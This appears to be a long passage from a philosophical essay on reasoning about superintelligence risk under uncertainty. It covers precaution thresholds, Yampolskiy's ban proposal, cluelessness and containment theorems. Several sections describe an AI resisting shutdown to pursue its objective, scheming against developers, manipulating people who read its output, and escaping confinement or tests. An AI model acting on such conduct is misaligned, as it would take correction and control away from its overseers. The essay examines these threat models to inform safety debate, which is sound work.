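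Suppose two people are both unsure about superintelligence. One has an argument that the probability of catastrophe is at most 0.1%. If the argument is good, she can reject the precaution. The other has no such argument and can only say that the probability is between 0.1% and 30%. He can't reject the precaution on the ground that the risk is too small, because most of his range is above 2%. But he also hasn't shown that the precaution is worth taking, because the bottom of his range is below 2%.

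Some philosophers would object to using a range. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, which discusses an argument by the philosopher Adam Elga, describes a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Many philosophers would say that there is no exact probability that the next object is toothpaste, and might give a range such as 10% to 80%. Elga thinks a rational person should have a single number. If he is right, the man with the wide range must pick a single number, but ignorance alone would still not justify picking one below 2%.

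The 2% figure holds only for this precaution. One that cost a hundredth of a unit and halved the probability would be worth taking if the probability were above 0.02%, so even the woman with the reassuring argument might have to take it if her estimate was close to 0.1%. She has rejected one precaution, but to dismiss the risk she would have to reject even the least costly one.

A larger loss lowers the threshold in the same way. If the catastrophe caused a loss of 10,000 units, the original precaution would also be worth taking at any probability above 0.02%. The philosopher Huw Price wants this principle to become as familiar as "correlation is not causation" (*Big Bang, Low Bar*, 2023). He was criticizing an editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". He argued that the burden of proof should be unequal when one kind of error would do more harm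 than the other. Courts put the burden on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Emergency rooms admit many patients who turn out to be well to avoid sending home one who is having a heart attack. Price thinks that if wrongly ignoring a danger could kill eight billion people, those who want to ignore it should carry most of the burden.

Price suggests, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk, the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights. That figure leaves out the cost of reducing the risk. In the example with 100 units at stake, a precaution that cost 60 units and halved the probability would not be worthwhile even if the catastrophe were certain. Price's low threshold is most convincing for cheap responses such as investigating the danger. It does not settle whether to accept a long delay, which would have large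 drawbacks of its own.

Price also answers the objection that nobody has an objective probability to put into the calculation. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers put the chance of a catastrophic failure at 1 in 100,000, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman asked put it nearer 1 in 100. Neither group had large statistical trials to go on, but somebody still had to decide whether to launch. The comparison is weaker than Price needs, as he partly concedes, because the engineers who warned about the shuttle's seals had designed the system, and nobody is that familiar with a superintelligence. But the managers weren't that familiar with the shuttle either, and their ignorance did not reduce the risk from the cold seals.

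### When the reassuring argument might be wrong

A person who has a reassuring argument also has to ask how far to trust it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how much difference this makes. When experts calculate the probability of a catastrophe, what they have really found is its probability if their argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe, A for the claim that the argument is sound, and P(X | A) for the probability of X if A is true. The overall probability is then

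P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the report contains a serious mistake and, if it does, one chance in a thousand that the disaster will happen. The reader's own estimate should be just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of that estimate comes from the possibility of a mistake.

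The same arithmetic applies to superintelligence. Suppose someone has an argument that the probability of catastrophe is 0.1%, is 90% confident that the argument is sound, and would put the probability at 30% if it were unsound. The total is 0.9 × 0.1% plus 0.1 × 30%, or about 3.1%. Given the earlier figures, this person should still take the precaution, even though they think the argument is very probably right. They would need to be about 94% confident in the argument to justify refusing it.

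Most of that total comes from the 30%. If that were 5% instead, the total would be about 0.6% and the person could refuse. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that the chance of disaster if the argument fails is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, and people who plead ignorance about superintelligence have no obvious way to choose it. But they can't set it near zero without a second reassuring argument.

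Expert arguments sometimes fail. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it released 15 because their model left out the part played by one form of lithium. In a closer parallel, physicists calculated that a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory had a chance below two in a billion per year of producing a kind of matter that would consume the Earth. The calculation had about thirty steps, so a one in ten thousand chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere, more than a million times the estimated risk. After the collider had been running for five years, the physicist Max Tegmark and Bostrom did find a flaw. The calculation treated the survival of the Earth and other bodies as evidence of safety without allowing for the fact that only survivors can look back, the same bias that affects the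 record of inventions. Correcting the mistake made the estimated risk even lower, so a flaw in a reassuring argument does not show that the danger is real.

The possibility that an estimate rests on a mistake matters most when the estimate is very small. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes a physicist who mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ when discussing the chance that CERN's Large Hadron Collider would create a dangerous black hole. If there were a one in a million chance that the physics was wrong, and a one in a million chance of disaster in that case, the total would be 10⁻¹², which is 10²⁸ times larger than 10⁻⁴⁰. That would still be tiny, but whether it was small enough would depend on the stakes.

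People could still dismiss the risk by adding independent arguments that it is low. The main safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider had three such arguments. The first was that any black holes should evaporate at once. The second was that if they did not, they should keep an electric charge, and the charged black holes that cosmic rays produce would already have done visible damage. The third was that even if both claims were wrong, black holes that could swallow the Earth quickly would also have swallowed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Suppose a sceptic about superintelligence had three independent arguments that the risk is 0.1%, each with a 10% chance of failing. All three would fail together only one time in a thousand, and even if the risk were 30% in that case, the total would be about 0.13%. But independent arguments are hard to find. Thorstad's argument that good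 ideas get harder to find and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that organisations adopt technology slowly look like separate reasons not to worry, but both might fail if AI systems came to do most AI research.

Chappell argues more broadly in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025) that being 99% confident in a model on which nothing terrible can happen does not show that little is at stake, because almost all the expected loss may come from the other 1%. This holds when the possible loss is large enough. It fails in the example with 100 units at stake, where even a rival model that made catastrophe certain would raise the probability of catastrophe only to 1%, below the 2% threshold. Chappell also accepts that people may give a claim a vanishingly small probability if they sincerely think the evidence warrants it, and that one high-stakes possibility can cancel another. For instance, if slowing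 AI in one country made a catastrophe elsewhere more likely, the added risk might offset the reduction.

### Tasks that fail by default

Doubt about one's own reasoning raises a very low estimate and, by the same formula, lowers a very high one. Sceptics often use the second effect to argue against pessimists. Lauro Langosco, an AI safety researcher, illustrates this in *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* (2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. A character called Alice says that every plausible path she can think of ends with AI taking over. Bob replies that people are bad at predicting new technology, so Alice should lower her estimate.

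Langosco thinks Bob is wrong about the cause of the disagreement. In a default-success task, accidents are rare and usually require several failures at once. A modern airliner may crash because the weather was bad, the radio failed and the pilot skipped a line of the checklist. A default-failure task goes wrong unless many things are done right. A new program usually crashes the first time its author runs it, and fixing one bug doesn't help if a second would crash it anyway. Langosco finds default failure in first attempts and in systems that a capable adversary is trying to break, and thinks advanced AI will be both.

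Surprises have opposite effects in the two kinds of task. If a company's head of security believes that its network is almost certainly insecure, telling her that she doesn't fully understand it should not reassure her, because her ignorance makes a break-in more likely. Langosco still allows for good surprises. He sketches how someone might go from 99% to 90% because regulation might provide an extra decade or researchers might get much better at understanding what goes on inside AI systems. Bob would have to name particular events like these that could help.

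A reader objected that nobody can call a task default-failure without a model of it. Putting AI in that category assumes that an accident would produce a superintelligence with more or less random goals, which sceptics dispute. Langosco agreed that the classification needs a model, and said the post alone should not convince a sceptic that the risk is high. Another reader compared the dispute to fear of a huge bomb made from a chemical that nobody has yet produced. Not knowing how to defuse the bomb is alarming once it exists, but uncertainty about whether anyone can make the chemical, or whether it would explode, is a reason for some calm.

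I think the objection succeeds against anyone who argues for pessimism from ignorance alone, but it does not support Bob, who argues for optimism from the same ignorance. Suppose Alice is 60% sure that AI is a task that fails by default, in which case she puts the chance of catastrophe at 90%, and she would otherwise put it at 5%. Her overall estimate should then be 56%. Bob can lower it by giving her reasons to doubt her 60%, but not by making general remarks about how hard prediction is.

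Takeoff speed matters because engineers need time to make a default-failure task safe. Flying was once such a task, and it became safe over decades as people studied crashes and changed the design. A four-month takeoff would leave AI developers with something closer to a first attempt.

### Dividing up the possibilities

In his reply to Cowen, Alexander says that anyone with total uncertainty about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. His example is "bloxors are greeblic", which contains two words he made up. He seems to rely on the principle of indifference, according to which we should treat possibilities as equally probable when we have no reason to favour one over another. The statement is either true or false, so each possibility gets a probability of 50%.

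But the answer depends on how we divide the possibilities. Suppose every bloxor is exactly one of greeblic, plonkish or sprantic. We are as ignorant about "bloxors are plonkish" and "bloxors are sprantic" as we are about "bloxors are greeblic", so by Alexander's rule each statement gets a probability of 50%, and the three add up to 150%. If we divide the possibilities into three from the start, each gets 33%. The probability has changed even though we have learned nothing about bloxors except how many categories there are.

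The same thing happens with superintelligence if we treat every possibility as equally likely. Extinction gets 50% if the possibilities are "everyone dies" and "someone survives", 33% if we split survival into "people survive but lose control" and "people stay in control", and 1% if it is one of a hundred stories. Alexander rejected the hundred stories because nothing guarantees that they are equally likely. Nothing guarantees that for two possibilities either, so his 50% has the same fault he found in the argument he attributed to Cowen.

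He has a partial defence in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, where he argues that people can sensibly give probabilities to events that happen only once, and that a probability doesn't have to show how much the person giving it knows. Someone can say 50% about a coin they have tossed a thousand times and 50% about something they know nothing about. That may be right, but it doesn't tell us how to divide up the possibilities in the second case. Sometimes a symmetry tells us how. As *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* points out, someone with almost no evidence about whether the number of people born in 1984 was even should still say about 50%, since odd and even numbers alternate. Nobody has found a comparable symmetry between survival and extinction.

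Pessimists can misuse the principle of indifference as easily as optimists can. *Counting arguments in AI safety* describes a popular argument that a superintelligence could end up with any of a vast number of goals, that people could survive only a tiny fraction of them, and that we should expect to die unless we have some reason to expect the safe ones. This repeats the reasoning of the hundred stories about aliens but reaches the opposite conclusion. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, criticise a related argument that AI systems will probably scheme against their developers because there are more possible schemers than non-schemers. By the same reasoning, they say, neural networks should nearly always memorise their training examples and fail on new ones, since there are more ways to do that than to learn the real pattern. Yet trained networks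 often do well on new examples. Training heavily favours some outcomes over others, so the number of possible outcomes of each kind is a poor guide to what it will produce.

### Why the argument needs a mechanism

Nobody can predict the long-run effects of a new board game. It might bring together two people whose grandchild starts a war. If ignorance alone were enough reason to take a risk seriously, we would have to take board games seriously as a threat to humanity, along with everything else whose long-run effects we can't predict.

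Ord and colleagues faced a version of this objection, that their method seems to forbid dropping a pencil. They reply that there is no plausible mechanism by which a falling pencil would destroy the world, so disaster is just as likely if we hold on to it, and the two possibilities cancel. They no longer cancel when there is a plausible mechanism, as with a collider, which concentrates energy in a way that could conceivably do something new to matter. Leaving the collider switched off removes that particular danger.

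We would know more about Alexander's starship than he suggests. Its builders could cross the space between stars, and anyone who can do so controls enough energy to devastate a planet. A faint light that astronomers couldn't identify would cause far less alarm, although we would know even less about it. The ship is frightening because its builders have great power and unknown intentions. The argument's second premise, that not knowing what will happen gives no grounds for a low probability, should therefore be limited to cases where there is a credible way for the harm to come about.

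In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), on his blog Reflective Altruism, Thorstad objects to writers who give a dramatic claim about the future a probability of 1% or so and then rely on the size of the stakes. Such claims are easy to invent. His example is the hypothesis that everyone in future will be tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols forever, which he says he would give a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. He argues that countless detailed claims about the long-term future compete with one another, and since they can't all be true, most must have tiny probabilities. He concludes that a strong claim without much evidence should get a trivial probability by default.

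This challenges the idea that ignorance never supports a low probability, and it succeeds for detailed claims. A story with five steps, each as likely as not given the ones before, has a probability of about 3%, and with ten steps the probability falls to about 0.1%. But the probability of a broad claim doesn't shrink this way, because many different stories would make the claim true. Thorstad aims mainly at very specific claims, such as that the risk of extinction is high now, will soon fall ten-thousandfold or more, and will stay low for a million years. "People will lose control of a superintelligence, with disastrous results" is much less specific, though it still requires somebody to build one. Chappell, in a comment on the post, said that people disagree about which claims are implausible at the outset, and that neither side may treat its own starting point as the one that needs no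 defence. That seems right, and it also counts against Price's wish to put the burden of proof on one side before anyone has looked at the evidence.

In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (2026), Chappell tries to say just enough to meet the demand for a mechanism. He argues that nothing in principle prevents people from building superintelligence, and that a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance that it will arrive within five years. He adds that nobody can be confident humanity would survive it for long, and that even without a sudden jump in ability, people might gradually lose power to AI systems. He concludes that the risk calls for urgent research and precautions, but leaves open which ones. One reader answered that any given decade has far less than a 1% chance of producing superintelligence unless there is strong evidence to the contrary, noting that a hundred years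 passed between Charles Babbage's plans for a general-purpose computer and the first electronic one. Chappell replied that a decade of startling progress, in which many experts think superintelligence may be close, is not just any decade. The reader's objection was at least the right kind, because it rested on a view about how technology develops, and evidence about current AI can count for or against that view.

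Chappell's premises leave out how a superintelligence would cause harm, but Russell offers one account. He argues that developers give machines objectives without being able to specify everything people care about, and that a capable machine will resist being switched off because it can't achieve its objective once it is off. He says sceptics have never explained why such a machine would have to remain under human control. They may reply that future systems won't pursue fixed objectives in this way. Both sides are then making claims about how a smarter system would behave, which the people who began this dispute said was impossible. Someone who holds that nothing at all can be known about a superintelligence can neither use Russell's argument nor rebut it.

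## The case that unpredictability defeats risk management

Such complete ignorance would also rule out the usual way of managing a risk. A swimming pool manager, for example, lists possible accidents, estimates how likely and how serious each would be, adds controls such as lifeguards and depth markings, and checks that the controls work. If none of these steps works for a superintelligence, one could conclude that nobody should build one, or that nobody can tell whether any precaution would help.

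### Which steps fail

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, explained the problem with the first step in an interview with the podcast The Great Simplification (2026). Engineers can test an AI that books flights because they can list its likely mistakes, such as choosing a flight that leaves after the passenger has to arrive. Nobody could write such a list for a system that invents new physics, and without a list of possible accidents, nobody can estimate how likely each one is.

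Some controls work without a list of the actions they must prevent. A fence keeps toddlers out of a pool, and cutting the power to a data centre stops an ordinary program, whatever either was going to do. Yampolskiy doubts that such controls would hold against a superintelligence. Researchers can safely study a computer virus on a machine with no outside connection, but anyone who reads a superintelligence's output gives it a chance to manipulate them. Vinge made much the same objection to Drexler's plan for confinement.

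Checking the controls is also difficult because a control may turn out not to work during the check. Developers have usually tested a system before deciding whether to release it, but Yampolskiy warns that a superintelligence could already be dangerous during the test and might escape before anyone reads the results.

People can often manage a risk if they can either foresee the failure or recover from it. Programmers release software with bugs they didn't foresee, and fix them when users complain. A skydiver may not survive a first failure, but parachute makers know how parachutes fail, so skydivers carry a spare. Risk management breaks down when people can neither foresee a failure nor recover from it. A slow takeoff would make this less likely, because developers could watch many weaker systems fail first, but only if the stronger systems failed in similar ways.

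### Yampolskiy's permanent ban

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, concludes that people can build "safer AI" but never completely safe AI. He bases this partly on a short proof that no person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, and partly on the principle that every security system eventually fails. In an interview, he compared a safe superintelligence to a perpetual-motion machine, because it would have to run forever without a serious mistake, even as it rewrote itself and people tried to hack it. He wants a permanent ban on general superintelligence, with the United States and China pressing every leading laboratory to stop at the same time. Developers could still build narrow systems, such as ones for curing particular diseases.

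The comparison with perpetual motion works if the danger stays constant. A 1% chance of catastrophe each year comes to about 63% over a century and near-certainty over a thousand years. But if the chance started at 1% and halved every year, the total over all future time would be only about 2%, so humanity would probably survive even though no year would be completely safe. Yampolskiy therefore needs to show both that the danger would never reach zero and that it would not fall quickly enough to keep the total risk low.

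He also writes that there is "no such thing as partial safety" when the possible effects are existential. Taken literally, this is wrong, because a measure that cut the chance of killing all eight billion people from 20% to 10% would save 800 million lives on average. The claim is more convincing as a standard for what developers should be allowed to do, because a developer who had reduced the risk to 10% would still have no right to impose it on everybody else.

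Losing control is also different from dying. Yampolskiy points out that babies are not in charge of the far more intelligent adults who look after them, yet they do much better than babies without parents. A proof that people can't control a superintelligence would not settle whether it would treat them well. Yampolskiy sees this as a choice between being cared for and being free, and many people would refuse to give up their freedom. But they would then be objecting to losing power, and would need a further argument to show that everyone would die.

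According to an interviewer, Yampolskiy has put the chance of AI eventually causing human extinction above 99%. Unpredictability alone can't support a figure that high, because an unpredictable system might leave people alone. In his 2020 paper, Yampolskiy also assumes that the first AGI will be, in effect, a random draw from the designs that are easiest to make, and that only a tiny minority of designs are safe. This counting argument has the same weakness as those Belrose and Pope criticised.

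### Why Yudkowsky and Soares would not build it

Yudkowsky does not think safe superintelligence is impossible. He objects, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, that a claim of impossibility covers every method anyone will ever think of, so one working method would refute it. Yet he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, also want the world to stop trying to build superintelligence. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that everyone will die if anybody builds one with anything like today's techniques and understanding of AI.

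Developers make modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until the outputs score well, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this to produce goals that nobody chose. They compare it to evolution, which favoured people who sought out energy-rich food, but whose descendants now enjoy sweeteners that contain no energy. They argue that a superintelligence that wanted something equally far from what its developers intended would have uses for the resources that keep people alive, and no reason to leave those resources to people.

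Yudkowsky and Soares do claim to know how the conflict would end. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, an answer on the book's website, uses the chess program Stockfish to make the same point as the Deep Blue example, that people can predict the winner without being able to predict the moves. If a superintelligence is like this, people can't prepare for its particular moves and have to get its goals right in advance.

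Developers would also have to succeed at the first attempt. While an AI is too weak to overpower humanity, they can study its mistakes and correct them. Once it is strong enough, a mistake may be final, so a method tested only on weak systems has to work on a strong one. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test thoroughly on the ground but can't retrieve if something fails in space. They want an international agreement to halt the work, with inspectors monitoring large collections of AI chips and governments ready to use force against a data centre that breaks the rules.

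Someone who thinks developers will learn most of what they need to know from weaker systems can reject this forecast. But the policy doesn't require the certainty in the book's title. A person who thought the chance of extinction was 10% could support the same halt, provided they also thought it would work and would not cause comparable harm. Unlike Yampolskiy, that person could also support lifting the halt once scientists understood AI much better.

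### The Statement on Superintelligence

People can also support a ban without accepting either forecast. The *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will proceed safely and keep the system under control, and the public strongly supports the project. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the launch on 22 October 2025 and named the conservative strategist Steve Bannon among the first supporters.

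The Statement puts the burden of proof on the builders, while Narayanan and Kapoor put it on anyone who wants to restrict AI. Under the Statement, development remains forbidden until its supporters have persuaded both scientists and the public. The scientists do not have to be certain, so their agreement is a weaker condition than the perfect safety that Yampolskiy thinks impossible. The public's agreement is a condition independent of safety, so the public could refuse a superintelligence that every expert considered harmless. The Statement doesn't specify how broad the consensus must be, who would decide that it existed, or how anyone would enforce the ban.

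The Statement's page shows 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from the same petition run by the campaign group Ekō. The Future of Life Institute's list of open letters gives 134,015, and the two counts may come from different dates. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety, including five Nobel laureates and the world's two most cited scientists. According to thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the organisers' polling found that 64% of people agreed with the Statement and 5% supported the status quo. These numbers are good evidence that a conditional ban is popular, but weak evidence about the danger, since people may sign because they fear for their jobs or privacy.

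In September 2026 two American legislators, Sanders and Casar, proposed a stricter law. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules, and imprison offenders for up to 20 years. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several employees of leading AI companies supported the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. The bill defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which is a far lower bar than the Statement's and arguably covers systems already in use.

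Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's president, has since focused on an earlier stage, the use of AI to build better AI. In the institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he urged the AI company Anthropic to stop pursuing this and to push for a law that would make its competitors stop too. If an intelligence explosion can turn human-level AI into superintelligence within months, banning the use of AI to build better AI would give inspectors more time to act than banning superintelligence itself.

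### Whether anyone can tell that a precaution helps

All these proposals assume that people can foresee the effects of a ban better than those of a superintelligence. *Cluelessness* (2016), by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, offers a way to examine that assumption. Greaves considers how anyone can choose between actions when most of the consequences are unforeseeable, and argues that this involves two distinct problems.

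She calls one of them simple cluelessness. Suppose you help an old lady across the road. You delay other people by a few seconds, some of them conceive a different child from the one they would have had, and one of those children might become a murderous dictator. These effects don't fade with time, and they are unlikely to cancel out exactly. But refusing to help could lead to a dictator in the same ways, and you have no reason to think either choice makes one more likely, so you can ignore the possibility and help her.

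In complex cluelessness, people have particular reasons to expect good long-run effects from an action, other reasons to expect bad ones, and no clear way to weigh them against each other. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bed nets to protect children from malaria. The nets save lives, which probably changes the size of the population for generations. There are serious arguments that a larger population would be good, and others that it would be bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, so nobody can simply cancel them out.

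A halt to AI development looks like a case of complex cluelessness. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% without a halt. On one model, a one-year halt lowers it to 7% because researchers use the time to make AI safer. On another, the halt raises it to 14% because less careful developers catch up. The halt reduces the overall risk only if you are more than about 57% confident in the first model. If you can only say that your confidence should be between 40% and 70%, you can't tell whether the halt would help.

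This doesn't justify continuing development, however, because someone who can't tell whether halting or continuing is better has no grounds for preferring either. Greaves considers several decision rules for people who have a range of probabilities instead of a single one, and under the most permissive rule both choices would be acceptable. Someone who uses cluelessness to reject every precaution is assuming that continued development needs no justification.

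Greaves also doubts that the problem is as deep as it feels. Governments face the same kind of uncertainty when deciding whether to go to war or raise taxes for schools, and individuals face it when choosing a job or deciding whether to have children. Most people use their judgement and act. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction fails and that the problem is worse than she thinks. But if it is right, the problem affects every decision, including whether to build a superintelligence.

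### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, go further and argue that safety measures may make things worse. They ask readers to imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. If you refuse, she will fall soon and perhaps break an ankle. If you give her the chalk, she will climb higher before she falls, and the fall may kill her, so you should refuse.

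The philosophers apply this reasoning to AI with four premises:

1. A safety failure is certain to happen at some point.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

A failure here is an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths. The conclusion is that we should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present the argument as a puzzle whose conclusion most people will find repugnant, and they ask critics which premise they reject.

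The natural objection is that failure is not certain. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety would have to become almost perfect as AI became more powerful. Fallible people have to design and operate the safeguards, and near-perfect safety requires ever greater precision, whereas a powerful system can do enormous damage without it. They add that even if safety and danger were evenly matched on average, danger would sometimes get ahead, and a single such occasion might be enough to cause failure.

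Suppose that without safety measures, AI is certain to cause a disaster that kills 10,000 people, after which everyone stops developing it. Safety measures would prevent that disaster, but development would continue and might later cause one that kills a million. The measures reduce the expected number of deaths only if the chance of the larger disaster is below 1%. So someone has to show that the larger disaster is very unlikely, not just that it might not happen.

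But the example assumes that the first disaster makes everyone stop. A climber with a broken ankle stops climbing, but AI companies might continue after a disaster. If they still faced the same risk of the larger disaster, refusing safety measures would only add 10,000 deaths. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar objection, in which a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack larger but reduces the total number of deaths. They answer that losing the village might lead the town to protect itself, and concede that the question then becomes complicated. The argument against safety measures therefore depends on a prediction about how people would respond to a disaster.

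Safety measures also differ in what they allow AI developers to do. Chalk only helps the climber go higher, but Cappelen and colleagues accept that handles fixed to the rock could be worth having, because she could also grab them to slow her fall. And if she can still come down, you can tell her to. The four premises only compare climbing with chalk to climbing without it. Governments might also be able to stop AI development, and Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on some AI research as one possible consequence of their argument.

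Cappelen and colleagues' reasoning is most useful as a warning about safeguards whose main effect is to make a more dangerous product acceptable. Someone who thinks a superintelligence is completely unpredictable cannot use it, because the first three premises are predictions. Cappelen and colleagues mention scepticism about such probabilities as a reply they have not explored.

### Precautions that leave room to change course

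Some precautions are useful even if people disagree about which model is right. One is being able to find out which is right and then act on it. In the example of the one-year halt, suppose you think the two models are equally likely. The average risk is 10.5% if you halt at once and 10% if you never halt. If you could first find out which model was true, you would halt only when halting reduced the risk, and the average risk would fall to 8.5%.

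This is a reason to support the more than 400 scientists who want an international AI regulator and public disclosure of AI security breaches (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). Reports of breaches would be useful to people whether or not they expect catastrophe. But detailed reports might also teach attackers new methods, and if the only way to learn how a superintelligence behaves is to build one, we may learn too late to prevent harm.

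Information is also useless to people who can't act on it. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help build the tools needed for a slowdown. People who disagree about a halt could all support building these tools, because doing so commits nobody to stopping. One danger, suggested by the doomed climber, is that companies might take greater risks because they believe they can always stop. Governments could reduce that danger by deciding in advance which test results would require a halt.

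An actual halt is harder to judge. It might give researchers time to solve the problem, but it might also drive the work into secret laboratories, or let computing power accumulate so that progress was much faster once the halt ended. A worldwide ban would need inspectors with great power, and governments could abuse that power. Bostrom's point about people who would die waiting for better medicine also applies here, and a longer halt would mean more of these deaths. Yampolskiy said in the interview that "not doing things is very easy", which is true for one person but much less true for every government and company at once.

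Yampolskiy's principle that every security system eventually fails also applies to a permanent ban, and he thinks a single uncontrolled superintelligence would be disastrous for everyone. A ban could still be worthwhile, since one that lasted thirty years would give people thirty more years of life and research, even if someone then broke it. But Yampolskiy discounts safeguards on AI systems because they only delay disaster, and by his own reasoning the same is true of a ban.

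## What can and cannot be known in advance about a smarter system

A safety engineer needs to predict only a few things about a superintelligence, and the proofs that it is unpredictable are about predicting everything. Yampolskiy's case for a permanent ban rests partly on a proof that people cannot predict what a superintelligence will decide. Other writers have drawn equally sweeping conclusions from theorems about computer programs. If people could predict nothing important about such a system, no amount of engineering would make it safe to rely on, but neither the proof nor the theorems show this.

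### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, sets out to show that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its goals. He argues by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. Then that person can make the same decisions as the superintelligence.
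3. So the person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.
5. So nobody can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.

Someone can predict a system's decisions without being as smart as the system. An exam supervisor with the answer key can predict nearly everything the best student will write without being able to solve any of the problems. Someone who is terrible at chess can predict a chess program's next move by running a second copy with the same settings on the same kind of computer. Extra time can also make up for slower thinking. A team of analysts might need a year to predict a decision that a system makes in a second.

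Yampolskiy could reply that the predictions come from the answer key and the second copy, while his proof concerns unaided people. Some of this help would also be hard to get, since running a copy of a superintelligence means building one, and the copy might be as dangerous as the original. It is therefore very plausible that people could not predict all of a superintelligence's decisions before building it, but the proof adds little support for that claim.

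The proof also shows only that anyone who tries to predict all of a smarter system's decisions will miss at least one, which leaves many that could be predicted. A chess beginner, for example, can often predict that a grandmaster will capture an undefended queen. The proof does not show that the decisions that matter for human survival are among the unpredictable ones.

People may be able to predict the overall result of a system's actions even when they can't predict the actions themselves. Yampolskiy himself says that we can usually predict how an ordinary physical process will turn out without knowing what each atom will do. Causing no mass harm is a similarly broad outcome, since an enormous number of different sequences of actions would lead to it. Yampolskiy also accepts that people can predict intelligent systems better than chance and can predict some outcomes.

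His paper contains a better argument for pessimism, which he takes from MIRI's work on "cognitive uncontainability". An agent is strongly uncontainable if it can win by methods that people could not have invented and would not understand even if they saw them in advance. A tenth-century castle builder could have listed every known way to breach a wall and still not thought of aircraft. This affects coarse predictions too, because anyone who predicts that a system will cause no mass harm has to rule out methods they have never heard of.

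How much we can know in advance about a smarter system's limits depends on how well we understand the subject. Chemists understand reactions well enough to be confident that no intelligence will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. Nobody understands human psychology that well, and con artists keep finding new ways to exploit it. A plan that relies on a guard never falling for anything a superintelligence says is therefore much less reliable than one that relies on chemistry. We can't infer from this whether a superintelligence would try to do harm, only what it might manage if it did.

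### Theorems about every possible program

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of what it predicts, running forever if the prediction is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs forever". The procedure would be wrong about that program whichever prediction it made.

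Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply this result to harm. Suppose a checker could examine any program and its input and always determine correctly whether running it would harm people. Take any program T with input I, and write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and then performs a harmful act. The new program does harm if T stops, but never reaches the harmful act if T runs forever. We could therefore use the checker to find out whether T stops, for every T and I. Turing proved that no procedure can do this for all programs and inputs, so the checker cannot exist. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that nobody can compute a strategy that stops a superintelligence whenever it would do harm and otherwise lets it act.

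In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice proved a more general theorem about properties that depend only on what a program computes, not on how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

These theorems are correct, but they concern a checker that has to work on every program. Alfonseca and colleagues say explicitly that Turing's result does not make every individual program unpredictable. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, is built on this point. It gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes, whose behaviour anyone can predict. Similarly, no method can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

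Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program, so predicting it would mean predicting all of them. CSER answers that developers could build a system that does not run arbitrary programs. Being able to run any program also doesn't make someone unpredictable. A person with pencil and paper could work through any program, but people don't choose which ones at random. CSER is right about the logic, but it is harder to say whether a superintelligence restricted in this way would still be useful. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt it, because engineers have proved software correct only in narrow cases such as train scheduling, whereas a superintelligence would take in the state of the whole world.

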